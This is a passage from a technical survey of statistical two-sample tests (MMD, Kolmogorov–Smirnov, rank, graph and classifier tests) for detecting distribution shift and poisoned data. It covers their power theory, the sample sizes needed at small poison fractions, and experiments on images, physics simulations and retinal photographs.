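| Block MMD | No blind spots; much noisier than full MMD | Normal approximation | Nbd |
| MMD with random Fourier features | Differences at frequencies not drawn | Permutation | Nℓd |
| Nyström MMD | Differences that the landmarks do not reflect | Permutation | Nℓd + Nℓ² |
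| Nearest neighbours, spanning tree | Plain crossing counts are weak on changes in spread | Permutation on a fixed graph | Up to N²d |
| Classifier | Differences the model cannot learn; data lost to training | Formula, or permutation of held-out tags | Training time |
| Transport rank-sum | Differences that leave mean ranks equal | Simulated once for given sample sizes | About N³ |
| Rank energy | None for continuous data | Simulated once for given sample sizes | About N³ |
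| Sliced KS | Directions not drawn; weak on changes in single features | Permutation | KN(d + log N) |
| Fasano–Franceschini KS | Little use beyond a few features | Permutation | N²d |
| Gaussianization with KS | Relations between encoded coordinates; discarded information | KS against encoded, held-out trusted points | Training time |

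## What theory says about power

A test with no blind spots will detect any difference given enough data, but it may need far more data than a developer has. The amount depends on the form of the difference, and no test is best for every form. Except where noted, the worked figures below assume two samples of n points each, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

### A shift in one feature or in all of them

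Suppose two samples have d independent features, each with variance 1, and differ only in the features' means. The length of the shift, δ, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the means. A sparse shift moves one feature's mean by δ, while a dense shift moves every feature's mean by δ/√d, or δ/10 with 100 features. If the developer knew the direction of the shift in advance, comparing the means along it would need n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ², or about 15.7/δ², examples per sample, where 1.96 is the two-sided 5% threshold in standard errors and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power.

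A developer who doesn't know the direction can compare the means one feature at a time. With 100 features, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.48 standard errors. For a sparse shift, this gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(3.48 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{37}{\delta^2},$$

or about 415 points per sample if δ = 0.3. The threshold grows roughly as √(2 log d), so n grows roughly as log(d)/δ². Extra features therefore cost little: going from 100 to 10,000 raises n by only 56%.

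Coordinate-wise testing does much worse on a dense shift, because each feature moves by only a tenth of the shift's overall size. Any of the 100 tests can raise an alarm, so each needs a power of only 1.6%. But even that takes a shift of 1.34 standard errors in every feature, which requires n ≈ 357/δ², nearly ten times as many points as for the sparse shift. The required n grows almost in proportion to d.

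MMD and energy distance give the same result for both shifts. With a wide bandwidth and a small shift, each behaves like the squared distance between the two sample means, which adds up the squared differences over all features. The signal in that sum is δ², however the shift is spread. Every feature adds noise, whether it has shifted or not, and the total noise has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. For the signal to stand out, n must therefore grow as √d/δ². Ramdas and colleagues derived the power as

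$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+n\delta^2}} + \frac{n\delta^2}{\sqrt{8(d+n\delta^2)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level. With 100 features, 80% power takes n ≈ 78/δ², or about 870 points at δ = 0.3.

| Test and type of shift | n, 100 features | n, 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise means, sparse | 37/δ² | 58/δ² |
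| Coordinate-wise means, dense | 357/δ² | 18,700/δ² |
| MMD or energy distance, either | 78/δ² | 712/δ² |

If the shift is spread evenly over k features, coordinate-wise testing needs less data than MMD up to about k = 4 with 100 features, and up to a little under k = 50 with 10,000. A developer who can't predict the form of the shift can run both tests, each at a 2.5% false alarm rate. With 100 features, this raises the sample size needed to detect a sparse shift with coordinate-wise testing from 37/δ² to 41/δ², and the sample size needed with MMD from 78/δ² to 88/δ². These increases are small compared with the extra data needed if the developer chooses the wrong test.

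The power formula applies in the limit as n and d both grow. Ramdas and colleagues assume that the two samples have the same covariances and that the features are linear mixtures of variables whose moments, up to the eighth order, factor as if the variables were independent. The shift must be small relative to the noise, and n must grow more slowly than d^2.5. Their proof covers bandwidths much larger than the median distance and a version of energy distance with an added bandwidth. They conjecture the same result for the median bandwidth and ordinary energy distance, and support the conjecture with simulations.

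They also proved that for Gaussian data with uncorrelated features of equal variance, no valid test can guarantee more power than this against every shift of length δ. Coordinate-wise testing is consistent with this limit because it gains power against sparse shifts but loses power against dense ones.

Strong correlations reduce power further. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the noise is √(8 tr(Σ²))/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the matrix's principal directions. If overall brightness accounts for half of the total variance of 100 pixels and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99 directions, the noise is about five times what it would be for uncorrelated pixels with the same total variance. A small shift unrelated to brightness would need correspondingly more data to detect.

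Hotelling's T², the classical multivariate test for a difference in means, avoids this by dividing by the estimated covariance matrix. But the developer has to estimate about d²/2 distinct entries in that matrix. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Bai and Saranadasa that the power of Hotelling's test falls to the false alarm rate as d approaches the number of points. MMD and energy distance don't need the covariance estimate. In the setting of the formula, they match the power of a high-dimensional mean test designed to avoid that estimate, and they can also detect differences other than a shift in the means.

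### How power falls with the number of features

Kernel tests once had a reputation for being largely unaffected by the number of features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that this reputation came partly from the examples researchers chose. Suppose the trusted data are standard normal in every feature and, with one feature, the incoming data have mean 1. With d features, the experimenter could set the incoming mean to (1, 0, …, 0) or to (1, 1, …, 1). Earlier experiments that used (1, 1, …, 1) found that power hardly depended on the number of features, while those that used (1, 0, …, 0) found that power fell quickly as features were added.

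Reddi and colleagues call a sequence of alternatives fair if the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant as d grows, because this divergence limits how well any test can tell them apart. For unit-variance Gaussians that differ only in their means, the divergence is δ²/2, where δ is the distance between the means. It stays at 0.5 for every d if δ is fixed at 1. If δ grows as √d, the divergence is d/2, or 50 with 100 features, so the problem gets easier as features are added.

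In simulations with fair alternatives, the power of MMD on Gaussian data with a shift in one mean fell as d grew at every bandwidth tried, and the median heuristic gave the highest power. With Laplace-distributed data and a Laplace kernel, power also fell at every bandwidth, but bandwidths much larger than the median gave higher power than the median did. Power also fell as d grew when the means were equal and one feature had variance 4 instead of 1.

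The reputation also comes from a theorem that the error in estimating MMD shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the number of features. But a test has to distinguish the estimate from zero, and under fair alternatives the true MMD also shrinks towards zero as features are added. Reddi and colleagues derived an approximation for Gaussian data with a bandwidth near the median. If the mean of one feature differs by 1, the approximation gives a squared MMD of about 0.033 with 10 features and 0.0036 with 100. When the number of features, d, is large, the squared MMD falls as 1/d at best, and exponentially if the bandwidth grows too slowly.

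They left a proof of how power itself declines for future work. Ramdas and colleagues settled the question for mean shifts a year later. With a suitable bandwidth, the true squared MMD falls as 1/d, but the noise in its estimate also falls, as 1/√d. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√d, and the developer can compensate with √d times as much data. Going from 100 to 10,000 features would take about ten times as many points, although the squared MMD is 100 times smaller.

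### Differences beyond the mean

The guarantee that Gaussian-kernel MMD can detect any difference between distributions, given enough samples, assumes a fixed number of features. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies what happens when the number of features grows along with the number of samples. It describes differences between distributions in terms of moments, which are averages of products of features. First moments are the means, second moments give the variances and covariances, and third and higher moments reflect properties such as skewness and heavy tails.

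The differences MMD can detect depend on how fast the total number of points N grows relative to the number of features d. If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance summed over all features. If N grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^1.5, MMD can also detect other differences in covariance, but nothing in the third or higher moments. To detect distributions that first differ at the fifth moment, N must grow at least as fast as d^3.5. For images with 784 pixels, d^1.5 is about 22,000 and d^3.5 is about 13 billion. These growth rates omit constants, so they don't give the sample size a particular test needs, but they suggest that with 50,000 images MMD responds mainly to low-order moments.

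With many independent features, the distances between points are all nearly equal, and over such a narrow range the kernel is almost a straight line as a function of squared distance. A test with an exactly straight kernel compares only means. The slight curvature that remains makes the test sensitive to differences in covariance, and still smaller departures from a straight line make it sensitive to higher moments. These signals are weaker, but the test can detect them with more data.

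Yan and Zhang assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded eighth moments. Their results on higher-order differences require bounds on higher moments. The bandwidth must be of the same order as the median. The variance in any direction must not grow with d, which rules out data in which every feature shares a common factor. Images violate this condition if overall brightness affects every pixel. The results on undetectable differences also assume that the two distributions are close in a precise sense.

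The leading terms of their expansion can be applied to the earlier example of a change in correlation. Take 100 standard normal features, uncorrelated in the trusted sample, and set the bandwidth to the median distance. Let F be the sum of the squared changes in all entries of the covariance matrix. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs approximately

$$n \approx \frac{28\,d^{3/2}}{F}.$$

If one pair of features acquires a correlation of 0.5, two entries change by 0.5, so F = 0.5 and the test needs about 56,000 points per sample. If the features form 50 separate pairs that all acquire this correlation, F = 25 and the test needs about 1,100 points per sample.

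Bandwidth matters more here than for mean shifts. Halving it cuts the figure for the single pair from 56,000 to about 14,000, because the kernel curves more over the same range of distances.

High dimension can make the threshold easier to set. Yan and Zhang proved that when the samples share a distribution, MMD divided by its standard deviation approaches a standard normal variable as N and d grow, with no restriction on their relative rates. They also gave an estimate of that standard deviation. If their assumptions hold, a developer with many features could take the threshold from a normal table instead of running permutations.

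### The efficiency of rank and graph tests

Rank tests discard the distances between values, so they can need more data than tests on the raw values. Statisticians measure this loss by Pitman efficiency. They let the difference between the distributions shrink at the rate 1/√N as the samples grow, so that detection stays possible but not certain. The efficiency of test A relative to test B is the sample size B needs divided by the sample size A needs for the same power, in the limit of large samples. An efficiency of 0.9 means that B needs 10% fewer points than A.

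For a shift in location, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of at least 108/125, or 0.864, relative to the t-test, the standard comparison of two means. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is equivalent to Mann–Whitney. The bound covers every smooth distribution, and for heavy-tailed data the efficiency can be arbitrarily large. Writing f for the density of the data and σ² for their variance, the efficiency is

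$$12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2.$$

The efficiency is 0.955 for normal data and 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Herman Chernoff and Richard Savage proved in 1958 that the efficiency never falls below 1 if the developer replaces each rank with the corresponding value from a normal distribution, called a Gaussian score.

*Pitman Efficiency Lower Bounds for Multivariate Distribution-Free Tests Based on Optimal Transport* (Deb, Bhattacharya and Sen, 2021) extends both results to the transport rank-sum test, with Hotelling's T² in place of the t-test. When the ranks come from a grid spread evenly over a cube, the efficiency is at least 0.864 for every smooth distribution with independent features. When the grid follows a normal distribution instead, the bound rises to 1. This higher bound also holds for elliptically symmetric distributions, whose density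 contours are ellipsoids, and for a class of linear mixtures of independent sources. None of these bounds depends on the number of features or requires the data to have finite moments.

The efficiency theorems apply in the limit where the sample size n grows and the number of features d stays fixed. Hallin and Mordant (2021), in *On the Finite-Sample Performance of Measure Transportation-Based Multivariate Rank Tests*, point out that the choice of grid makes no difference in this limit but does affect the test on finite samples. Matching Hotelling's T² is also little help when d is close to n, because T² then has almost no power. Deb and colleagues found their rank tests competitive with popular alternatives in high-dimensional simulations, but the efficiency theorems don't explain that result.

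MMD computed on transport ranks also has provably nonzero efficiency relative to ordinary MMD. This efficiency depends on the chosen false alarm rate and power, so there is no simple bound like 0.864.

Graph tests have a more serious weakness. Deb and colleagues note that Pitman efficiency is zero for the Friedman–Rafsky spanning-tree test, nearest-neighbour tests and Rosenbaum's cross-match test, which divides the pooled points into close pairs and counts the pairs with one point from each sample. When the difference between the distributions shrinks as 1/√N, the power of these tests falls to the false alarm rate, while MMD keeps some power.

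Graph tests have zero efficiency, but they still detect any fixed difference given enough data. Each time the difference halves, a test with nonzero efficiency needs about four times as much data, and a graph test eventually needs more than that. This is a disadvantage against an attacker who can keep the poison fraction low.

### Small poison fractions

Suppose clean data have distribution P, and an attacker replaces a share ε of the delivery with points from a distribution R. The incoming distribution is then

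$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q - P = \varepsilon\,(R - P).$$

Poisoning a fraction ε of the data changes every probability and average in proportion to ε. The gap in KS, the difference between P(X < Y) and 1/2 in Mann–Whitney, and the MMD between the two distributions also change in proportion to ε. The noise in a difference of averages falls as 1/√n, so the sample size needed grows as 1/ε², and halving the poison fraction quadruples it. The squared MMD follows the same rule, because its signal is proportional to ε² and its noise under the null hypothesis is proportional to 1/n.

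Take one feature with clean values from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose 1% of the incoming values are poison from N(3, 1). The poison raises the incoming mean by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A two-sided comparison of means needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 17{,}400$$

points per sample. The poison also increases the variance of the incoming data slightly, which raises the figure to about 18,200.

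For Mann–Whitney, a random clean value is smaller than a random poisoned one with probability 0.983. With 1% poison, P(X < Y) therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.483 = 0.50483. The estimate of this probability has a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n), which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{6 \times 0.00483^2} \approx 56{,}000.$$

Mann–Whitney needs about three times as much data as the comparison of means here, because a few values move a long way and a value that already exceeds nearly all the others can hardly rise in rank by moving further. In an ordinary shift, all the values move a little and the ranks reflect most of the change. For such a shift in normal data, the test's efficiency relative to the comparison of means is 0.955.

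If the attacker moves the poison from 3 to 10, the comparison of means needs only about 2,300 points, after allowing for the larger variance. Mann–Whitney still needs about 52,000, the minimum for any 1% poison. Gaussian scores reduce the problem because they give more weight to extreme ranks. By a rough calculation, they need 24,000 points for poison centred at 3. For KS, the largest gap between the distribution functions is 0.0087, and the alarm threshold falls to that level at about 49,000 points per sample.

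Mann–Whitney sometimes needs fewer points than a comparison of means to detect poison. This happens when poisoned values exceed nearly all clean values but lie less than 1.7 standard deviations above the clean mean. This is possible for features such as file sizes or numbers of links, where a few enormous clean values can inflate the standard deviation.

A developer who knew to check values above 3 could detect the shift with far fewer points than any of these tests need. In the clean data, 0.13% of values exceed 3, compared with 0.63% in the incoming data. Comparing these shares takes only about 2,400 points per sample.

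| Test, with poison from N(3, 1) | n at 1% poison | n at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values above 3 | 2,400 | 100,000 |
| Mean | 17,400 | 1.74 million |
| Mann–Whitney | 56,000 | 5.6 million |

The first row rises by a factor of about 40 instead of 100. When clean values are rare in the region the test examines, much of the noise at 1% comes from the poison itself, and that part shrinks with ε. If clean data never enter the region, a single point there is evidence of tampering. The required sample size then grows only as 1/ε. At a poison fraction of 1%, 300 incoming points contain at least one poisoned point about 95% of the time. The 1/ε² rule therefore applies to poison that lies among clean data, or to tests that average over the whole distribution.

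Combining the rule with the figures for sparse and dense shifts gives approximate sample sizes, since a mixture of clean and poisoned points does not exactly fit the model behind the power formula. Suppose there are 100 independent features and 1% of the points are poisoned. If each poisoned point moves by three standard deviations in the same single feature, then δ = 0.03, and coordinate-wise means need about 41,500 points per sample while MMD needs about 87,000. If each poisoned point instead moves by one standard deviation in every feature, then δ = 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and MMD needs about 7,800 points per sample while coordinate-wise means need about 36,000. With the same dense shift but only 0.1% poison, MMD needs about 780,000 points per sample, and a full calculation would involve 1.2 trillion pairs of points.

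Trusted data may be scarcer than incoming data, and more incoming data cannot fully make up for this. With n trusted and m incoming points, the noise in a comparison of means is √(1/n + 1/m), which never falls below 1/√n. With 5,000 trusted points, the smallest shift that the test detects with 80% power is about 0.04 standard deviations, even with unlimited incoming data. For poison centred at 3, that corresponds to a poison fraction of 1.3%.

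## Experiments on shifted data

The power formulas assume independent or Gaussian features, which real images and measurements rarely have. Three studies compared one-dimensional and multidimensional tests on data that the researchers had altered themselves, so they knew which alarms were correct. Neither type of test performed better in all three studies. The choice of features often mattered as much as the choice of test, and some of the measured differences came from how the researchers set up the comparison.

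### Altered digits and photographs

Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. From each dataset they took 10,000 unaltered images as the trusted sample and altered another 10,000 to make the incoming one. They tested ten shifts. Three added noise at increasing strengths, and three rotated, translated and zoomed the images, also at increasing strengths. One replaced images with adversarial examples, altered slightly to make a classifier misread them. One removed images of a single class, such as the zeros in MNIST. The last two applied medium-strength rotation, translation and zoom, one while also removing images of that class and the other while keeping only that class.

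The shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each experiment ran on five random splits of the data, and an alarm at the 5% level counted as a detection. KS tests used up to 10,000 incoming images, but MMD tests used at most 1,000 because MMD's computation grows too quickly with the sample size.

Before most of the tests, the researchers turned each image into a shorter list of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the training images vary most, while a random projection chooses directions without using the data. They also used the encoder of an autoencoder, once with trained weights and once with random ones. Each of these methods gave 32 features. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the original images and used the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination of method and test detected.

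| Features | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Random projection | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Classifier outputs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

With 1,000 images, the best KS pipeline detected 0.70 of the shifts and the best MMD pipeline 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that KS did so well despite the Bonferroni correction, but the two pipelines use different features. On identical features, KS was ahead by 0.20 on classifier outputs, slightly behind on autoencoder features and level on the rest. Each rate comes from 300 runs (ten shifts, two datasets, three percentages and five splits), so a difference of 0.01 is meaningless and even 0.05 could be chance, but 0.20 is too large to be chance.

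That gap probably has to do with the bandwidth. A well-trained classifier gives most images a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the others, so two images from different classes lie about 1.4 apart. With ten equally sized classes, about 90% of pairs come from different classes, so the median heuristic bases the bandwidth on this distance. If noise lowers the classifier's typical confidence from 0.999 to 0.99, the distances barely change. KS uses only the order of the values, so it can still detect the drop.

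The average also depends on which shifts the researchers chose. KS on classifier outputs detected 83% of the adversarial shifts, compared with 40% for MMD on the untrained autoencoder. This type of shift accounts for half of the overall gap between the two pipelines, and it suits classifier outputs because adversarial examples are made to change them. MMD detected strong noise every time, compared with 87% of the time for KS. Neither did well on weak noise (10% for KS and 7% for MMD).

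With 10,000 images, KS beat the best MMD result on every set of features. MMD used fewer images, but a developer would face the same limit if the full MMD required too much computation to run on all the data. Rabanser and colleagues did not try the versions of MMD that need less computation and could have used all 10,000 images.

At the 10% setting, the best KS pipeline detected 0.54 of shifts from 1,000 images and the best MMD pipeline 0.44, again on different features. Both figures overstate how well the tests detect small changes. One of the ten shifts left only a single class in the delivery, whatever the stated percentage, and another always rotated, moved and zoomed half of the images. KS detected these two shifts every time. Without them, its detection rate at 10% falls to about 0.43, and that of MMD falls to between 0.30 and 0.35. However, the shift that removes 10% of a class is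 much smaller than the stated 10%, because it changes only about 1% of the delivery.

Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on half of each sample to tell trusted images from incoming ones. It detected 21% of shifts from 100 images, 51% from 1,000 and 67% from 10,000. With small samples, it had too few images to learn from.

### Features from inside a network

If classifier outputs make KS more powerful, other features from the same network might work even better. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) kept the test the same and changed only the features, which separates the effect of the features from that of the test more cleanly than the comparison of pipelines does.

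A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each connection multiplies the number it receives by a weight. For a chosen layer, Arnal and colleagues record the result on every connection as a matrix G(x) for the image x. They then average these matrices over training images of each class i and measure how far the new image's matrix is from each average:

$$\phi_i(x) = \left\|G(x) - \bar{G}_i\right\|.$$

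With ten classes this gives ten features, the same number as the classifier's outputs, so the Bonferroni correction is equally strict for both.

The experiments used noise, blur and geometric changes at six strengths, applied to 25%, 50% or 100% of the images in five datasets, among them MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaged over all settings, the KS test with 1,000 images had a power of 80.4% on the inner-layer features and 59.2% on the outputs. With 100 images, its power was 40.7% and 24.7%. The difference was sometimes much larger, as on MNIST with half of the images strongly blurred, where the test with 100 images had a power of 92% on the inner-layer features and 5% on the outputs.

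A network trained to recognize digits should give the same answer for a blurred 7 as for a sharp one. Each layer can discard more information about the blur, and the final outputs may retain almost none of it. This would also explain why earlier layers sometimes worked better for detecting shifts. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, tests on features from the last layer had an average power of 44.9%, slightly below the 46.2% for tests on the outputs, but tests on features from two layers earlier reached 53.7%.

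The inner-layer features did not improve detection of label shift, where only the class proportions change. The outputs already summarize the network's information about the class. Combining both sets of features did not help much either, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

Changing the features raised the average power by 21 percentage points at 1,000 images, about as much as the largest difference between KS and MMD in the table above. Arnal and colleagues did not run MMD on the new features, so their results don't show which test would work better with them.

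All these methods map many different images to the same short list of numbers, so the distribution of images can change while the distribution of their features does not. Rabanser and colleagues think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they say they do not offer their approach as a defence against an attacker.

### Changes in single features and in correlations

Grossi and colleagues work in particle physics, where researchers want to replace slow simulations with faster generative models and must check that these produce the right distribution. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of articles intended to set statistical standards for this and other uses of machine learning in physics.

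Instead of counting detections, Grossi and colleagues looked for the smallest change ε at which a test's average statistic reached its 95% threshold, so a lower ε means a more sensitive test. They compared the average KS statistic over the features ("mean KS"), the two sliced tests and MMD. They also included the Fréchet Gaussian distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two samples:

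$$\left\|\mu_1-\mu_2\right\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right).$$

This distance cannot detect any difference beyond means and covariances.

Some of their data came from a single Gaussian distribution with correlated features, and some from a mixture of several Gaussian clusters. To change the means, they added a random amount between −ε and ε to each feature. To change the correlations, they shuffled a fraction ε of each feature's values among the points, which leaves each feature's distribution unchanged. The table gives the smallest detectable ε with 20 features and 50,000 points per sample.

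| Test | Means, mixture | Means, single Gaussian | Correlations, mixture | Correlations, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KS | 0.005 | 0.048 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

At ε = 1 the shuffling is complete, and above that the researchers also stretched the features. Mean KS detected the change only once they did, at ε around 1, which confirms that it is insensitive to correlations. The sliced tests detected the change when only 2% to 4% of the values had been shuffled.

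On the mixture, mean KS was the most sensitive test for every kind of change except correlations, often by a factor of about ten. On the single Gaussian this advantage disappeared. Grossi and colleagues think KS benefits from the mixture's several peaks. The width of the peaks probably matters too. The researchers gave the clusters random standard deviations between 0 and 1. With five clusters and 20 features there are 100 such values, and the smallest is likely to be about 0.01. If a cluster that narrow holds a fifth of the points, moving it by 0.005 opens a gap of about 0.04 between the distribution functions. At this sample size, a single KS test can detect a gap of only 0.009. MMD and the other multidimensional tests compare the same movement with the much larger spread of the whole mixture.

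Mean KS also differs from coordinate-wise testing with a Bonferroni correction in that it averages over the features. Averaging works well here because each change affects all the features, but it would dilute a change in a single feature.

The results for MMD apply only to the fourth-power kernel. Grossi and colleagues chose it because it has no bandwidth to tune, and they left a comparison with the Gaussian kernel for future work. Their changes all affected means, variances or correlations, so the experiments never tested the kernel's inability to detect differences in higher moments. MMD also did badly on some changes it can detect in principle. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to every feature of the single Gaussian, MMD needed noise with a standard deviation of 0.74 to detect the change, compared with 0.32 for mean KS and 0.17 for the Fréchet distance.

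The units of the features can also affect how sensitive a multidimensional test is. Grossi and colleagues also tested simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, with three features per jet. In the original units, some features take much larger values than others. After the researchers rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, the smallest detectable change in correlations fell from 0.80 to 0.08 for MMD and from 0.22 to 0.006 for the Fréchet distance. Rescaling does not affect mean KS, because it preserves the order of each feature's values. A developer who doesn't rescale the data could conclude that a multidimensional test is weak when the units are causing the poor result.

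None of the practical tests came close to the theoretical limit set by the likelihood-ratio test, which requires exact knowledge of both distributions. That test detected changes in the means as small as 0.0002 on the mixture and 0.006 on the single Gaussian. The best practical tests needed changes about 23 and 9 times as large, respectively.

### Measured running times

To set their thresholds, Grossi and colleagues compared pairs of 50,000-point samples from the unaltered distribution, using 10,000 pairs for the mixture and 1,000 for the jets. Dividing the total time by the number of pairs gives the approximate time per comparison.

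| Test | Mixture, total | Mixture, per comparison | Jets, total | Jets, per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KS | 155 s | 0.016 s | 1,907 s | 1.9 s |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 338 s | 0.034 s | 129 s | 0.13 s |
| Sliced KS | 509 s | 0.051 s | 4,382 s | 4.4 s |
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | 2,795 s | 0.28 s | 1,794 s | 1.8 s |
| MMD | 13,860 s | 1.4 s | 3,504 s | 3.5 s |

MMD took 89 times as long as mean KS on the mixture, but less than twice as long on the jets. Each KS comparison was more than 100 times slower on the jets than on the mixture, although the jets have only 3 features and the mixture has 20. The software caused this slowdown, because Grossi and colleagues could run the KS tests efficiently in parallel when they generated fresh data but had trouble doing so when they resampled a fixed dataset. The sliced Wasserstein test was fast in both cases.

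The times also depend on how the developer sets the threshold. Grossi and colleagues had to calculate new similarities for every pair of samples. A permutation test for MMD avoids this, and coordinate-wise KS needs only one comparison per delivery when its formula sets the threshold. In line with the theory, MMD slowed down most with larger samples, and the Fréchet distance with additional features.

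Sliced Wasserstein looks like a good compromise for large samples in which correlations might change. On the jets and their particles, its results usually matched those of the other tests within the uncertainties, and it was up to fifty times faster.

### Subgroups in retinal images

Rotation and noise visibly alter individual images, but a delivery can also differ from the trusted sample when every image looks ordinary, for example because it comes from a different group of patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) studied this problem in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, using 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients. They wanted to monitor software that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

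The trusted data contained all groups, while the incoming data contained only one, such as women or patients with another eye disease. Koch and colleagues compared three tests. One trained a large neural network to separate trusted from incoming images, then compared its average outputs on images it had not trained on. Another applied KS with a Bonferroni correction to the five outputs of the grading software. The third was MMD with a deep kernel, in which a neural network f learns features that help to separate the samples:

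$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-c)\,g_a(f(x),f(y)) + c\right]g_b(x,y).$$

Here g_a and g_b are Gaussian kernels, and c sets the weight of the learned features. The researchers trained f to maximize the MMD on the training images.

With 500 training images from each dataset and 500 for testing, the classifier detected every shift in image quality and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases. The other two tests did equally well on the eye diseases but worse on image quality. KS, which does not need to train on incoming data, detected every eye disease shift even with only 100 test images. This makes sense because other diseases affect the software's grades.

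Only the classifier detected the shift to images from women only. It needed 30,000 training images from each side, and then raised an alarm 79% of the time with 500 test images. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs. About 60% of the trusted images came from women, so the shift amounted to replacing the other 40% of the sample. Even a change this large can be hard to detect if the new images look almost the same as the ones they replace.

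A similar pattern appeared with ethnicity. Latin American patients made up 69% of the training data. The classifier needed about 2,000 training images to detect a change to Latin American patients alone almost every time, and the other two tests missed it. All three tests detected changes to smaller groups more easily because these altered the ethnic mix more.

Image size confounds this comparison. Deep-kernel MMD needed too much memory for the full-size images of 512 by 512 pixels, so Koch and colleagues reduced them to 96 by 96 for this test. To measure the effect of the reduction, they also ran the classifier on the small images. The table shows detection rates with 1,000 training images.

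| Shift | Test images | Classifier, full size | Classifier, small | Deep-kernel MMD, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Other eye diseases | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image quality | 100 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Image quality | 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Ethnicity | 500 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Sex | 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
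| Sex | 500 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Koch and colleagues conclude that image size was not a key reason for the weaker results of deep-kernel MMD. The table supports this for image quality and other eye diseases, where the classifier did at least as well as MMD on small images. But MMD did better on ethnicity with 500 test images, and also on sex, though its detection rate for sex was still low. Even at full size, 1,000 training images were too few for the classifier to detect the change in sex. The control therefore can't show whether MMD would have detected that change with 30,000 full-size training images.

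The network's design also mattered. With 500 test images, the classifier detected every change in image quality, but when Koch and colleagues replaced it with a small four-layer network, the detection rate fell to 0.18. An earlier study had found that deep kernels outperformed classifiers on simpler data. Koch and colleagues found the opposite, and they suspect this is because researchers know much more about training classifiers than kernels. If they are right, the ranking could change as methods for training kernels improve.

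### What simulated shifts can show

Researchers who create the shift themselves can repeat an experiment many times and measure how often a test is right. Arnal and colleagues repeated each setting 1,500 times, which leaves little doubt about the power in that setting. Researchers can also vary the strength of a change or the share of altered points while keeping everything else fixed. They can check the false alarm rate by comparing two samples of unaltered data. That rate stayed near 5% for all three tests on the retinal images.

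The average rates are harder to carry over to other data. A KS detection rate of 0.70 means that the test detected 70% of a particular mixture of shifts, whose strengths Arnal and colleagues chose to range from almost undetectable to very easy to detect. A different range would have changed both averages, and probably the gap between them.

Simulations can also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. When researchers split one dataset at random, both halves come from the same distribution, but clean deliveries from different months or hospitals usually don't. A test with a 5% false alarm rate in the simulation might therefore reject most of these deliveries, and the rejections would be statistically correct. Developers can estimate how often this will happen by running the test on past deliveries that turned out to be harmless. Koch and colleagues recommend a similar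 trial on historical shifts from a medical product already in use.

Dependence between points causes another problem. The retinal dataset has about four images per patient, and images of the same patient tend to resemble each other. A delivery of 500 images from 125 patients therefore carries less information than 500 images from different people. A threshold that assumes the images are independent will be too low, and the test will raise too many false alarms. In a permutation test, the developer can avoid this by reassigning whole patients instead of single images.

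### Harmful and harmless shifts

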